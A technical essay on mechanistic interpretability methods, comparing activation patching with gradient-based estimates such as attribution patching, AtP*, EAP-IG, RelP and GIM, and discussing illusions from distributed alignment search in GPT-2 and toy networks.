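Noising and denoising ranked individual heads differently. On 1,000 IOI pairs whose corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising score of all 144 heads, 2.575. Its interaction was −2.281, so its noising score was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The heads that detect the repeated name and the previous-token heads that support them (4.11's group) ranked higher by noising. All nine were in the top 26 by noising but only one was by denoising, probably because a signal that a name is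 repeated is of little use in a prompt whose names are all different.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising quantity the "pure" indirect effect because it excludes what the bypass contributes. The label is too strong, since swapping the roles of the two prompts turns one score into the other, apart from its sign. Which score is "pure" therefore depends on which prompt serves as the baseline, and when both prompts are valid IOI sentences, nothing about the network determines that choice. They also propose reporting the interaction and treating a large value as a sign that the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, which seems more helpful than the label.

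Scores for single components also don't add up to their joint effect. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had already been replaced. No single number describes the contribution of those 118 heads, because whether they help or harm depends on whether the circuit is intact.

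Standard test cases would have revealed little of this. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so they know in advance how the models work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models and found practically no interaction in 99 of them.

### How the corruption and the measure change the findings

Which components appear important also depends on details other than the direction of patching, such as how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda, using only denoising, compared adding random noise to the representation of a key word with replacing tokens, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and on IOI. On factual recall, restoring MLPs five layers at a time gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. The peak was barely visible when the subject was replaced with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Across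 different numbers of adjacent layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Noise may give misleading results because it disrupts more than the information of interest. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the second "John" was changed to "Mary", they behaved the same way with the names' roles swapped. With noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered 0.49 of the gap, compared with 1.04 when tokens were replaced. Noise also made head 0.10, which helps with the task, look harmful on two of the three measures.

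The choice of word to corrupt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", every combination of corruption and measure missed at least two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first mention of each name instead, almost every combination found all three. Changing the second mention alters which name is the right answer, while changing the first mentions also alters what the names are, so a head that copies a name is easier to find.

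Measuring effects by the change in probability can miss a component because a probability cannot fall below zero. Head 11.10 writes against the correct name, so restoring it should lower that name's probability. But in the corrupted run, the original correct name already had a probability of only 0.03, which left almost no room for it to fall. The head's measured effect was −0.022, just short of the −0.027 that Zhang and Nanda required to count a head as found. They did find the head when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

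They recommend the logit difference partly for this reason, but it has its own weakness. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch that only damages the model can make it less confident in that answer and so seem to help. In the earlier example, where the clean run gave 3.5 and the corrupted run −3.5, a patch that left the model with no preference between the names would score 0.5 without restoring any information. Checking the two logits separately would reveal the problem.

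An intervention's effect can be measured on something other than the model's answer, and sometimes it should be. Even if one event depends counterfactually on a second, and the second on a third, the first may not depend on the third. In a philosophers' example that Mueller borrows, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, a component can affect a later component without changing the final output.

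Mueller shows how the choice of measure affects an explanation of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. An earlier study measured effects on the next token and traced the behaviour to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it found nothing that led up to that feature. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature's own activation and found a chain from features for specific numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

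### Whether counterfactuals are easy to obtain

Two papers seem to disagree about whether experiments like these yield counterfactuals. Mueller writes that "counterfactuals are easy to obtain" in neural networks, because researchers control the whole computation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues, with Mueller as second author, call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision.

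Mueller uses "counterfactual" for any activation that a component would not take on the given input without an intervention, including zeros and means. Joshi and colleagues use it for a third-level claim in Pearl's sense, about what would have happened in a particular case. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a counterfactual distribution as the distribution of an outcome under one treatment among units that actually received another. The two uses are compatible, since the average effect of mean ablation over 1,000 prompts involves counterfactual values in Mueller's sense but supports only an interventional claim in Pearl's.

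Rerunning the model with the new value settles a claim about what changing an activation would have done on one prompt, so "largely unverifiable" does not describe such claims. Necessity is one of them, because Joshi and colleagues define it as whether ablating a set of components would have changed the output for a specific input. They list as an open question when patching and counterfactuals coincide in transformers. The two coincide for the logits on one prompt, as long as the claim specifies which activation changes and to what value.

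A chatbot normally picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. If the original run complied and a rerun with a new activation refuses, the refusal may be due to the activation or to a different random draw, so the researcher has to hold the draws fixed too. Claims about concepts are harder to test. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" doesn't specify which numbers to write into which layer, and a researcher can use a patching run to verify the claim for only one such choice. People concerned with safety probably care most about claims of this kind.

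A patching result supports a claim about the effect of a specific replacement on a specific measure over a specific set of inputs. For example, replacing head 9.9's output on 1,000 IOI prompts with its output on prompts with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by 0.294 on average. Putting its IOI output into the runs with unrelated names raises the logit difference by 2.575. Neither result implies that head 9.9 is responsible for the answer. Similarly, if replacing a layer's activations makes a model refuse a set of harmful requests, the layer affects refusal on those requests. Such a change may also work elsewhere in the model, and finding out whether the effect extends to new kinds of jailbreak would require testing them.

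## Whether gradients can stand in for interventions

Gradients are attractive mainly because patching components one at a time is slow. Patching is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for finer parts of larger models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron once per text position, since its value differs between positions. On that count, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

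Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass works from the output towards the input, multiplying the slopes of successive steps, so it can reuse the calculation for a late component for every earlier component that feeds into it.

### A slope as a small intervention

The gradient of the output y with respect to an activation a is the value that

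[y(a + ε) − y(a)] / ε

approaches as ε shrinks towards zero. Here y(a + ε) is the output after someone adds ε to the activation. A gradient is therefore the effect of an intervention, per unit of change, when the change is very small. This distinguishes it from the evidence that a probe gives. A probe could predict the output of the three-neuron network from neuron c, but the gradient with respect to c is zero.

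People who accept gradients as causal evidence can agree that causal claims need interventions, because a gradient measures the effect of a very small one. But researchers usually want to know the effect of a large change, such as replacing a head's value on one sentence with its value on another, and the effect of a small change may not predict this.

Let a be the activation before the patch and a + δ the activation after it. Taylor's theorem gives the new output as

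y(a + δ) = y(a) + gδ + ½Hδ² + remainder

where g is the gradient at a, and H is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term and estimates the effect as gδ. If the component's value is a vector, gδ is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the two vectors. The estimate is exact when the rest of the network responds linearly between the two values.

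Suppose y = 2a − a² and a patch moves a from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. The slope, 2 − 2a, is 2 at the starting point, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2. The second derivative is −2, so the second-order term is −1. Adding it brings the estimate to exactly 1, because this function has no higher-order terms.

Zhang and Wang use the second-order term both to correct estimates and to decide which ones to distrust. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

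R = |Hδ²| / (2|gδ|)

In the example, R is 2/4, or 0.5, and the error is half the estimate. When R is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. The name is slightly confusing, because a high score means an unreliable estimate.

Integrated gradients avoids the second derivative by averaging the slope along the path from the old value to the new one, then multiplying by δ. In the example, the slope falls steadily from 2 to 0, so both its average and the result are 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this method recovers the whole change however much the slope varies along the path, if the average uses enough points.

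| | a from 0 to 1 | a from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | −1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 0 |
| With second-order correction | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | −1 |

The second column shows a more serious failure, which researchers call saturation. At a = 1 the curve is flat, so the estimate is zero even though the patch removes the entire output. The reliability score then has a denominator of zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite, which at least flags the component.

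### Integrated gradients with several components

Integrated gradients gives the same result as patching when there is only one component. When there are several, the researcher has to choose what values the others take while one moves along its path.

In the earlier network, y = min(1, a + b), and a and b both copy the input. If a moves from 0 to 1 while b stays at 0, the slope with respect to a is always 1, so integrated gradients gives 1. If b stays at 1 instead, the slope is always 0 and the result is 0. These are the denoising and noising scores from activation patching. But if the input itself moves from 0 to 1, a and b rise together, and the output reaches 1 when both are at 0.5, then stays there. Each neuron has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each scores 0.5.

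| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising one neuron | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, both moving | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The score of 0.5 divides the total change of 1 equally between the two neurons, as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, also does here. Using more points will not move the score towards 0 or 1, because it measures something different from a single patch, which measures the effect of changing one neuron while the other stays fixed. Attribution patching, supposedly the cruder method, agrees exactly with patching in this network, because the slope with respect to a is 0 when both neurons are at 1 and 1 when both are at 0.

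Zhang and Wang make the same distinction between moving one head at a time and moving everything at once. Moving one head at a time estimates the effect of a patch. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes for each prompt, which they estimate would take about 25 days per task on one GPU. Patching every head exactly would take only about 1,024 forward passes per prompt. This form of integrated gradients therefore takes more computation than the measurement it estimates. Researchers who use integrated gradients to save time have to move everything at once, which addresses the question about shares instead.

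### How close the estimates come

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between components. They compared the estimates with the results of real patching on a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The R² was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the patching scores.

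In Syed and colleagues' comparison, attribution patching's estimates were often wrong, but there is no sign that they were generally too large. Syed and colleagues took the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 to suggest that the method makes an edge look about twice as important as it is. But a weak correlation flattens the line by itself, and a slope of 0.531 with an R² of 0.27 implies that the two sets of scores had almost the same spread. The outliers that Syed and colleagues examined were overestimates, and for those the output followed a curve that bent downwards, as in y = 2a − a².

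Even so, the estimates worked well for finding circuits. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest scores and compared them with circuits that other researchers had published for three tasks. On two tasks, these edges matched the published circuit better than those kept by ACDC, an automated search that tests edges by patching and removes those with little effect. ACDC did better on the third when it used a different output measure.

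These results are compatible because a method can recover a circuit just by ranking its edges above the others. On IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits are an imperfect standard because people found them by hand. Matching such a circuit doesn't show that the individual scores are right. Running ACDC on the edges the gradient method kept gave better results than the gradient method alone.

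Zhang and Wang tested more models and tasks. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of the true scores. The five-step correction splits the patch into five smaller moves and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each.

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
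|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M | IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Factual recall | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 410M | Factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

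The errors are much larger on factual recall than on IOI, and they do not depend simply on model size. They affect which heads a researcher would pick out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five heads with the highest estimates included 78% of the true top five on IOI, but only 46% on factual recall. The one-step correction can also increase the error. In Pythia 410M on IOI, it more than doubled the error because the patch is so large that the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the path.

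For head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, the one-step correction raises the score from 0.174 to 0.404 and the rank from 27th to 12th, but patching gives 0.765 and 7th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, so the method flags the estimate as unreliable. However, that score corresponds to a predicted error of 132% of the uncorrected estimate, and the actual error is 340%.

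The large errors that remain on factual recall are hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients one head at a time, which should approach the exact patching effect as the number of points grows. On factual recall in Pythia 410M, its error with ten points was 63.9%, almost the same as the 64.4% left by the five-step correction. On IOI in the same model, going from ten points to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%, although more points should have reduced it. A sharp bend between the points could explain this. The gradient calculation and the patching run also may not have measured exactly the same replacement, in which case part of the remaining error isn't due to gradients at all.

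How the prompts are corrupted may matter too. For factual recall, Zhang and Wang replaced the token at one fixed position with a random word. In a separate test, they swapped one named thing for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, and a one-step correction removed 54% of the average error in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia 410M. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table because that test averaged over all heads, not just the top five, but they suggest that gradients may do better on factual recall with more natural replacements.

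Results from one model may not carry over to another of the same kind. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right" or replacing a word with a synonym, and estimated how much each layer contributed to the change in the robot's predicted movement. The correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, for π0.5.

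The disagreement in π0.5 was worst for changes of direction. In four layers, attribution patching gave effects close to zero or slightly positive, while patching gave strongly negative ones. Leaving out changes of direction raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they were not the only cause. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature of π0.5 makes its gradients unreliable.

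### Whether the error comes from the component or from what follows

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, so correcting for the component's own nonlinearity cannot be enough. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the whole path from the neuron to the output. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

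Researchers can score a neuron at its weighted sum, z, or at its activation, f(z), where f is a nonlinear function. Kramár and colleagues point out that the choice makes no difference to activation patching, because replacing z also replaces f(z). It makes a large difference to the gradient-based estimate. In Pythia 2.8B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.4% at z and 6.2% at f(z). The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so most of the error at z must come from the neuron's own nonlinearity. A correction based on the curvature of f failed, probably because the curvature at one point is a poor guide to how f behaves over a large change in z.

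Their explanation fits attention heads better. A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear step, so any error in its score must arise later. Researchers can therefore reduce the error for neurons by choosing where to take the gradient, but they have no such easy option for heads.

### Recomputing the nonlinear steps

Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP\*, a version of attribution patching with two repairs. The first deals with saturated attention. An attention head scores each earlier token and converts the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which becomes very flat when one token receives nearly all the attention.

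Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.998, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is about 0.0025. If a patch lowers the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The linear estimate from the gradient is −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02, about one forty-fourth of the true change. AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. This assumes that the softmax is the main source of error and that the rest of the network is nearly linear.

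The second repair is for direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose that a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the estimate each time, and averages the absolute values, so it misses a component only if the effects cancel in every version. This requires one backward pass per layer and discards the sign of the effect.

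Kramár and colleagues checked the second repair on the three neurons it helped most in Pythia 12B. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as one would expect if large contributions had cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect routes. The researchers also found that cancellation depends on the pair of prompts, so the repair makes less difference when one averages over many pairs.

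### Averaging the gradient or changing its rules

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the network on several blends of the vectors that represent the words of the clean and corrupted prompts, then averages the gradients. Hanna and colleagues used five blends. In the three-neuron network, their formula with five blends gives a and b 0.4 each, so averaging over so few blends can miss part of the total.

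EAP-IG also works when the output measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a popular measure of how far the patched model's next-word probabilities are from the original ones. Plain attribution patching gives every component a score of zero on this measure, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero in the original run and its slope there is therefore also zero. EAP-IG avoids this by using the slopes at the blends, which are nonzero.

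Hanna and colleagues judged the scores by keeping only the selected edges, corrupting the rest, and measuring how well the network still performed a task. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG did at least as well as those from EAP. Circuits chosen by exact patching scores did better than both on some tasks. Since EAP-IG moves all components together, it may find a better group of edges without being more accurate about any single edge.

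The method assumes that it is reasonable to measure a slope at a blend of two prompts, although no real text produces such an input. It also needs a corrupted prompt whose words line up with those of the clean one, a requirement that *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists for the whole EAP family. *Beyond Patching* adds that scoring edges with the KL divergence optimises the same quantity that researchers often use to evaluate the resulting circuit. This helps find a circuit that scores well, but it makes the score a weaker independent check.

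RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, multiplies the difference between the two activations by coefficients from a set of rules for passing credit backwards, instead of by the gradient. In comparisons on eight models, including GPT-2, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, it came closer to activation patching than the gradient did, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. But its coefficients are not slopes, so they can't be justified as the effects of small interventions. The case for RelP therefore depends on its agreement with patching in the models tested.

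*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM). In the backward pass, GIM adjusts the gradient through the softmax, holds the scale in layer norm fixed, and normalises the gradients. It mainly targets what the paper calls attention self-repair. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with identical vectors, lowering one token's score moves attention to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, although the head depends on the pair.

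In this case, though, the gradient agrees with patching, since replacing either score alone would also change nothing. GIM in effect counts what a component would contribute if its substitute were not there as part of its importance. That may be a sensible way to look for circuits, but it should make GIM worse at predicting single patches. In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. But in their smaller comparison on 20 prompts, it reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so the evidence isn't entirely consistent. The paper that introduced GIM tested the three changes separately and found that each one helped, but leaves open why.

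### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Another approach is to measure the exact effects of a few components by patching them, then use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. Suppose that five neurons have estimates of 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and true effects of 3.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Patching the second neuron reveals an error of 0.1, and adding 0.1 to the other estimates corrects the last three and slightly improves the first. Patching the first neuron instead reveals an error of 1.0, and adding 1.0 to the other estimates makes them all far too high.

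Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, therefore patch a sample of components with large, medium and small estimates. They add the median error in the sample to every estimate they haven't checked, and use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements in each layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma 2 9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. When they took the correction from the largest estimates alone, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

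This works when many errors on a prompt have the same sign and a similar size. Zhang and colleagues also tried carrying errors over from one set of prompts to another, assuming that attribution patching misestimates a given head's effect in much the same way each time. On factual recall in two Qwen models, this reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. On IOI, it raised the error by 52% in one of the same models, probably because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large. The reduction on factual recall suggests that the errors there are consistent across prompts, whatever causes them.

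A lower average error did not always help identify the most important components. On single prompts, the method and the simpler checking procedure both found nearly all the top ten neurons, so the correction may not be worth the extra work for someone who wants only a short list.

### Variation from one sample to another

All of these repairs aim to bring the estimate closer to the patching effect on given prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) instead examines how much the results of EAP-IG vary when researchers repeat the analysis. It measures the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.89 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.64 for the greater-than task in Llama 3.2 1B. Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 94 edges in the first case and 78 in the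 second.

The paper also compared EAP with exact edge ablation across individual IOI sentences in GPT-2 small. The gradient scores were generally smaller and had a smaller standard deviation, but they varied more relative to their mean. The exact effects also varied, so some of the instability comes from how the network behaves on different sentences. Using gradients adds more instability, and reporting a single circuit from a single sample hides both sources.

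### Two broader objections

Gradient methods may produce plausible scores that don't reflect anything the network has learned. One way to check this is to replace the trained weights with random ones and recalculate the scores. If the ranking hardly changes, it can't be evidence about what training produced.

This objection can also apply to attribution patching, even though it calculates the gradient from the weights. Its score is the product of the gradient and the difference δ between two activations, and δ can dominate. A head whose output differs greatly between two prompts may rank highly even if the model's output barely depends on the head. Randomising only the weights after the component leaves δ unchanged, so it tests the gradient's contribution separately. This check is especially useful for RelP and GIM, which replace or alter the gradient. Passing it shows only that a score depends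 on the trained weights, and the score may still be wrong.

A second objection is that some requirements on a score make it impossible to infer what researchers want to know. Integrated gradients satisfies a requirement called completeness, meaning the scores add up to the total change in the output. Suppose one network computes y = a and another computes y = 4a − 3a². Changing a from 0 to 1 changes both outputs from 0 to 1, so any complete method must assign a score of 1 to a in both networks. But lowering a from 1 to 0.9 reduces the first output to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.17. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether a small reduction in a would lower the output or raise it.

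The argument assumes that the score is complete, that the network could be either of these functions, and that the researcher has no other evidence. If any of these assumptions is rejected, the conclusion no longer follows. If the network is known to be linear, a score of 1 determines the component's effect at every value. The ordinary gradient at a = 1, which is not a complete score, distinguishes the two networks because it is 1 in the first and −2 in the second. The objection gives no reason to prefer patching, because replacing 0 with 1 has an effect of 1 in both networks. It counts against treating any single number as a description of how a component behaves at every value.

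### Screening, trusting and rejecting

Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients to choose candidates and activation patching to test them. If the gradient overstates a component's effect, patching soon reveals the error. But a component with a low estimate may never get tested, as would happen to head 4.11 if someone patched only the top 20 heads. In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, they found the largest effects with much less computation this way than by patching components in random order.

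To limit the risk of missing something, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an overlooked effect could still be. The calculation assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up. In the OR gate, only a group that contains both a and b changes the output. If such arrangements are common, the researcher may miss a pair that matters even if the bound on each component's own effect holds.

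Zhang and Wang would accept the gradient estimate without patching when the reliability score is low, and correct it when the score is high. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. They also prove a bound on the error, but it depends on how quickly the curvature changes along the path, which they could only estimate from three points. With those estimates, the bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B, so it is useful for deciding where to look more closely but is not a guarantee.

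A gradient gives the exact effect of a small enough change, and a patch also measures the effect of only one particular change, so it is too strict to say as a general rule that gradients are not causal evidence. That position is reasonable for a claim about replacing one activation with another when nobody has compared the gradient estimates with patching in the model concerned. The results for π0.5 show how little a gradient may reveal about such a replacement.

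Researchers often don't need to rely much on gradient estimates for attention heads, since patching all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on a few prompts is practical. With billions of neurons or edges, they can patch only a small fraction. The claim that the rest don't matter then depends almost entirely on their gradients, and researchers are least likely to check that part of the result.

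## Whether an altered network still shows the original mechanism

Researchers check gradient estimates against activation patching, but a patched network is no longer quite the network they want to explain. The objection to inferring a network's mechanism from patches has three premises:

1. A patch can put the network into an internal state that no input produces.
2. In that state, later components may respond through routes that they never use on ordinary inputs.
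3. Those routes can lead to the output that the researcher expected.

So a patched network can produce the expected output through a mechanism it doesn't use in ordinary runs, and the output alone doesn't show that the patched component has its supposed role in those runs. The argument shows only that this can happen. How much it matters depends on how often it happens and with which interventions.

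### States that no input produces

Denoising neuron a in the three-neuron network creates such a state, because no input gives a = 1 and b = 0. Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025) that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose a class of inputs produces activations that fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, which includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. For almost any shape, some pair of natural activations can be combined in this way to give a point outside it. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, because each coordinate can then take any of its values whatever the others are.

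Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. These results establish the first premise, but they don't show how the altered activations affect later components.

### A network with a dormant pathway

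*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs a small network in which a patch succeeds through a pathway the network does not normally use. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first neuron carries the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second has a large output weight but is dormant, because its value is 0 on every input. Only the third passes the input to the output.

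A researcher can patch along a direction that mixes neurons, instead of patching a single neuron. The base run is the one that the researcher alters, and the source run supplies the new value. Let the base input be 1, the source input 3, and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which gives equal weight to the first two neurons:

1. The base state is (1, 0, 1), and its projection on the direction is 1/√2.
2. The source state is (3, 0, 3), and its projection is 3/√2.
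3. The difference is √2. Moving the base state that far along the direction adds (1, 1, 0) and gives (2, 1, 1).
4. The output is 0·2 + 2·1 + 1·1 = 3.

The output is now what the source input would have given, although neither neuron carries the signal in ordinary runs. The second neuron has the value 1, which no input produces.

| What is patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
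| First neuron | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| All three neurons | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

The direction lies in the plane of the first two neurons, yet patching that whole plane has no effect. The two inputs differ in the disconnected neuron's activation, and patching along the diagonal direction turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant neuron's activation.

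### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

Few people would choose such a direction by hand, but an automated search might. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction, or a subspace of several directions, in five steps:

1. Propose a simple algorithm that the network might follow, containing a variable such as "the repeated name comes first".
2. Choose a place in the network and start with a random direction there.
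3. Patch along the direction between many pairs of prompts, and compare each output with what the algorithm would give if its variable took the source's value.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to bring the two closer, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
5. Test the direction on new pairs. The share of outputs that match the algorithm is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

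The training depends only on the output. In the small network, it would score the diagonal direction and the third neuron equally, since both patches give exactly 3.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They looked at the last token of the sentence for the signal that controls which position the name movers avoid. One search covered the neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to have no significant role in the task. The other covered the residual stream after that layer, which the signal has to pass through. They patched in values from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference means that the model has no preference between the names on average.

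| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "unread part" is a larger version of the disconnected neuron in the small example. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the direction's effect disappeared. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. When they removed the part of the residual-stream direction that the three name movers don't read, its effect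 hardly changed.

They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Evidently, a search can find a working direction in this MLP even if the MLP has learned nothing relevant.

### The reply of Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions exist but deny that they are illusions. Their best argument is that calling one direction real and another illusory depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

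Describe the hidden state of the small network by its extent along (1, 1, 0)/√2, along (−1, 1, 0)/√2, and along the third neuron. On input x, these are x/√2, −x/√2 and x. The output weights in the same coordinates are √2, √2 and 1, so the network computes

output = x − x + x

The supposedly illusory direction now carries the input on every ordinary run, and the output depends on it. A second direction cancels its contribution, and the third neuron adds another copy of the input. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the original description, in which one neuron is disconnected and another is dormant. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one correct abstraction, meaning a high-level account whose variables can be matched to parts of the network.

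They add that there is no reason to expect natural activations to avoid directions that later weights ignore. A method that looks for how a network represents something will therefore often find directions that include a part those weights ignore. They regard this as a geometric fact that interpretability methods should be able to reveal.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded, in a footnote, that the labels in the small network are artificial. They argue that GPT-2 is different, because a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Without such mixing, the MLP would have to contain two signals about name position that cancel almost exactly. The same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two components that exchange information, which they find implausible. The result with random weights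 supports them, because it shows that cancelling pairs of directions are so easy to find that finding one is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the test that removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output. In the small network, the part of the third neuron's direction that does affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector without rescaling it moves the output by 0.4 instead of 2, so the neuron that everyone agrees carries the signal would fail the test.

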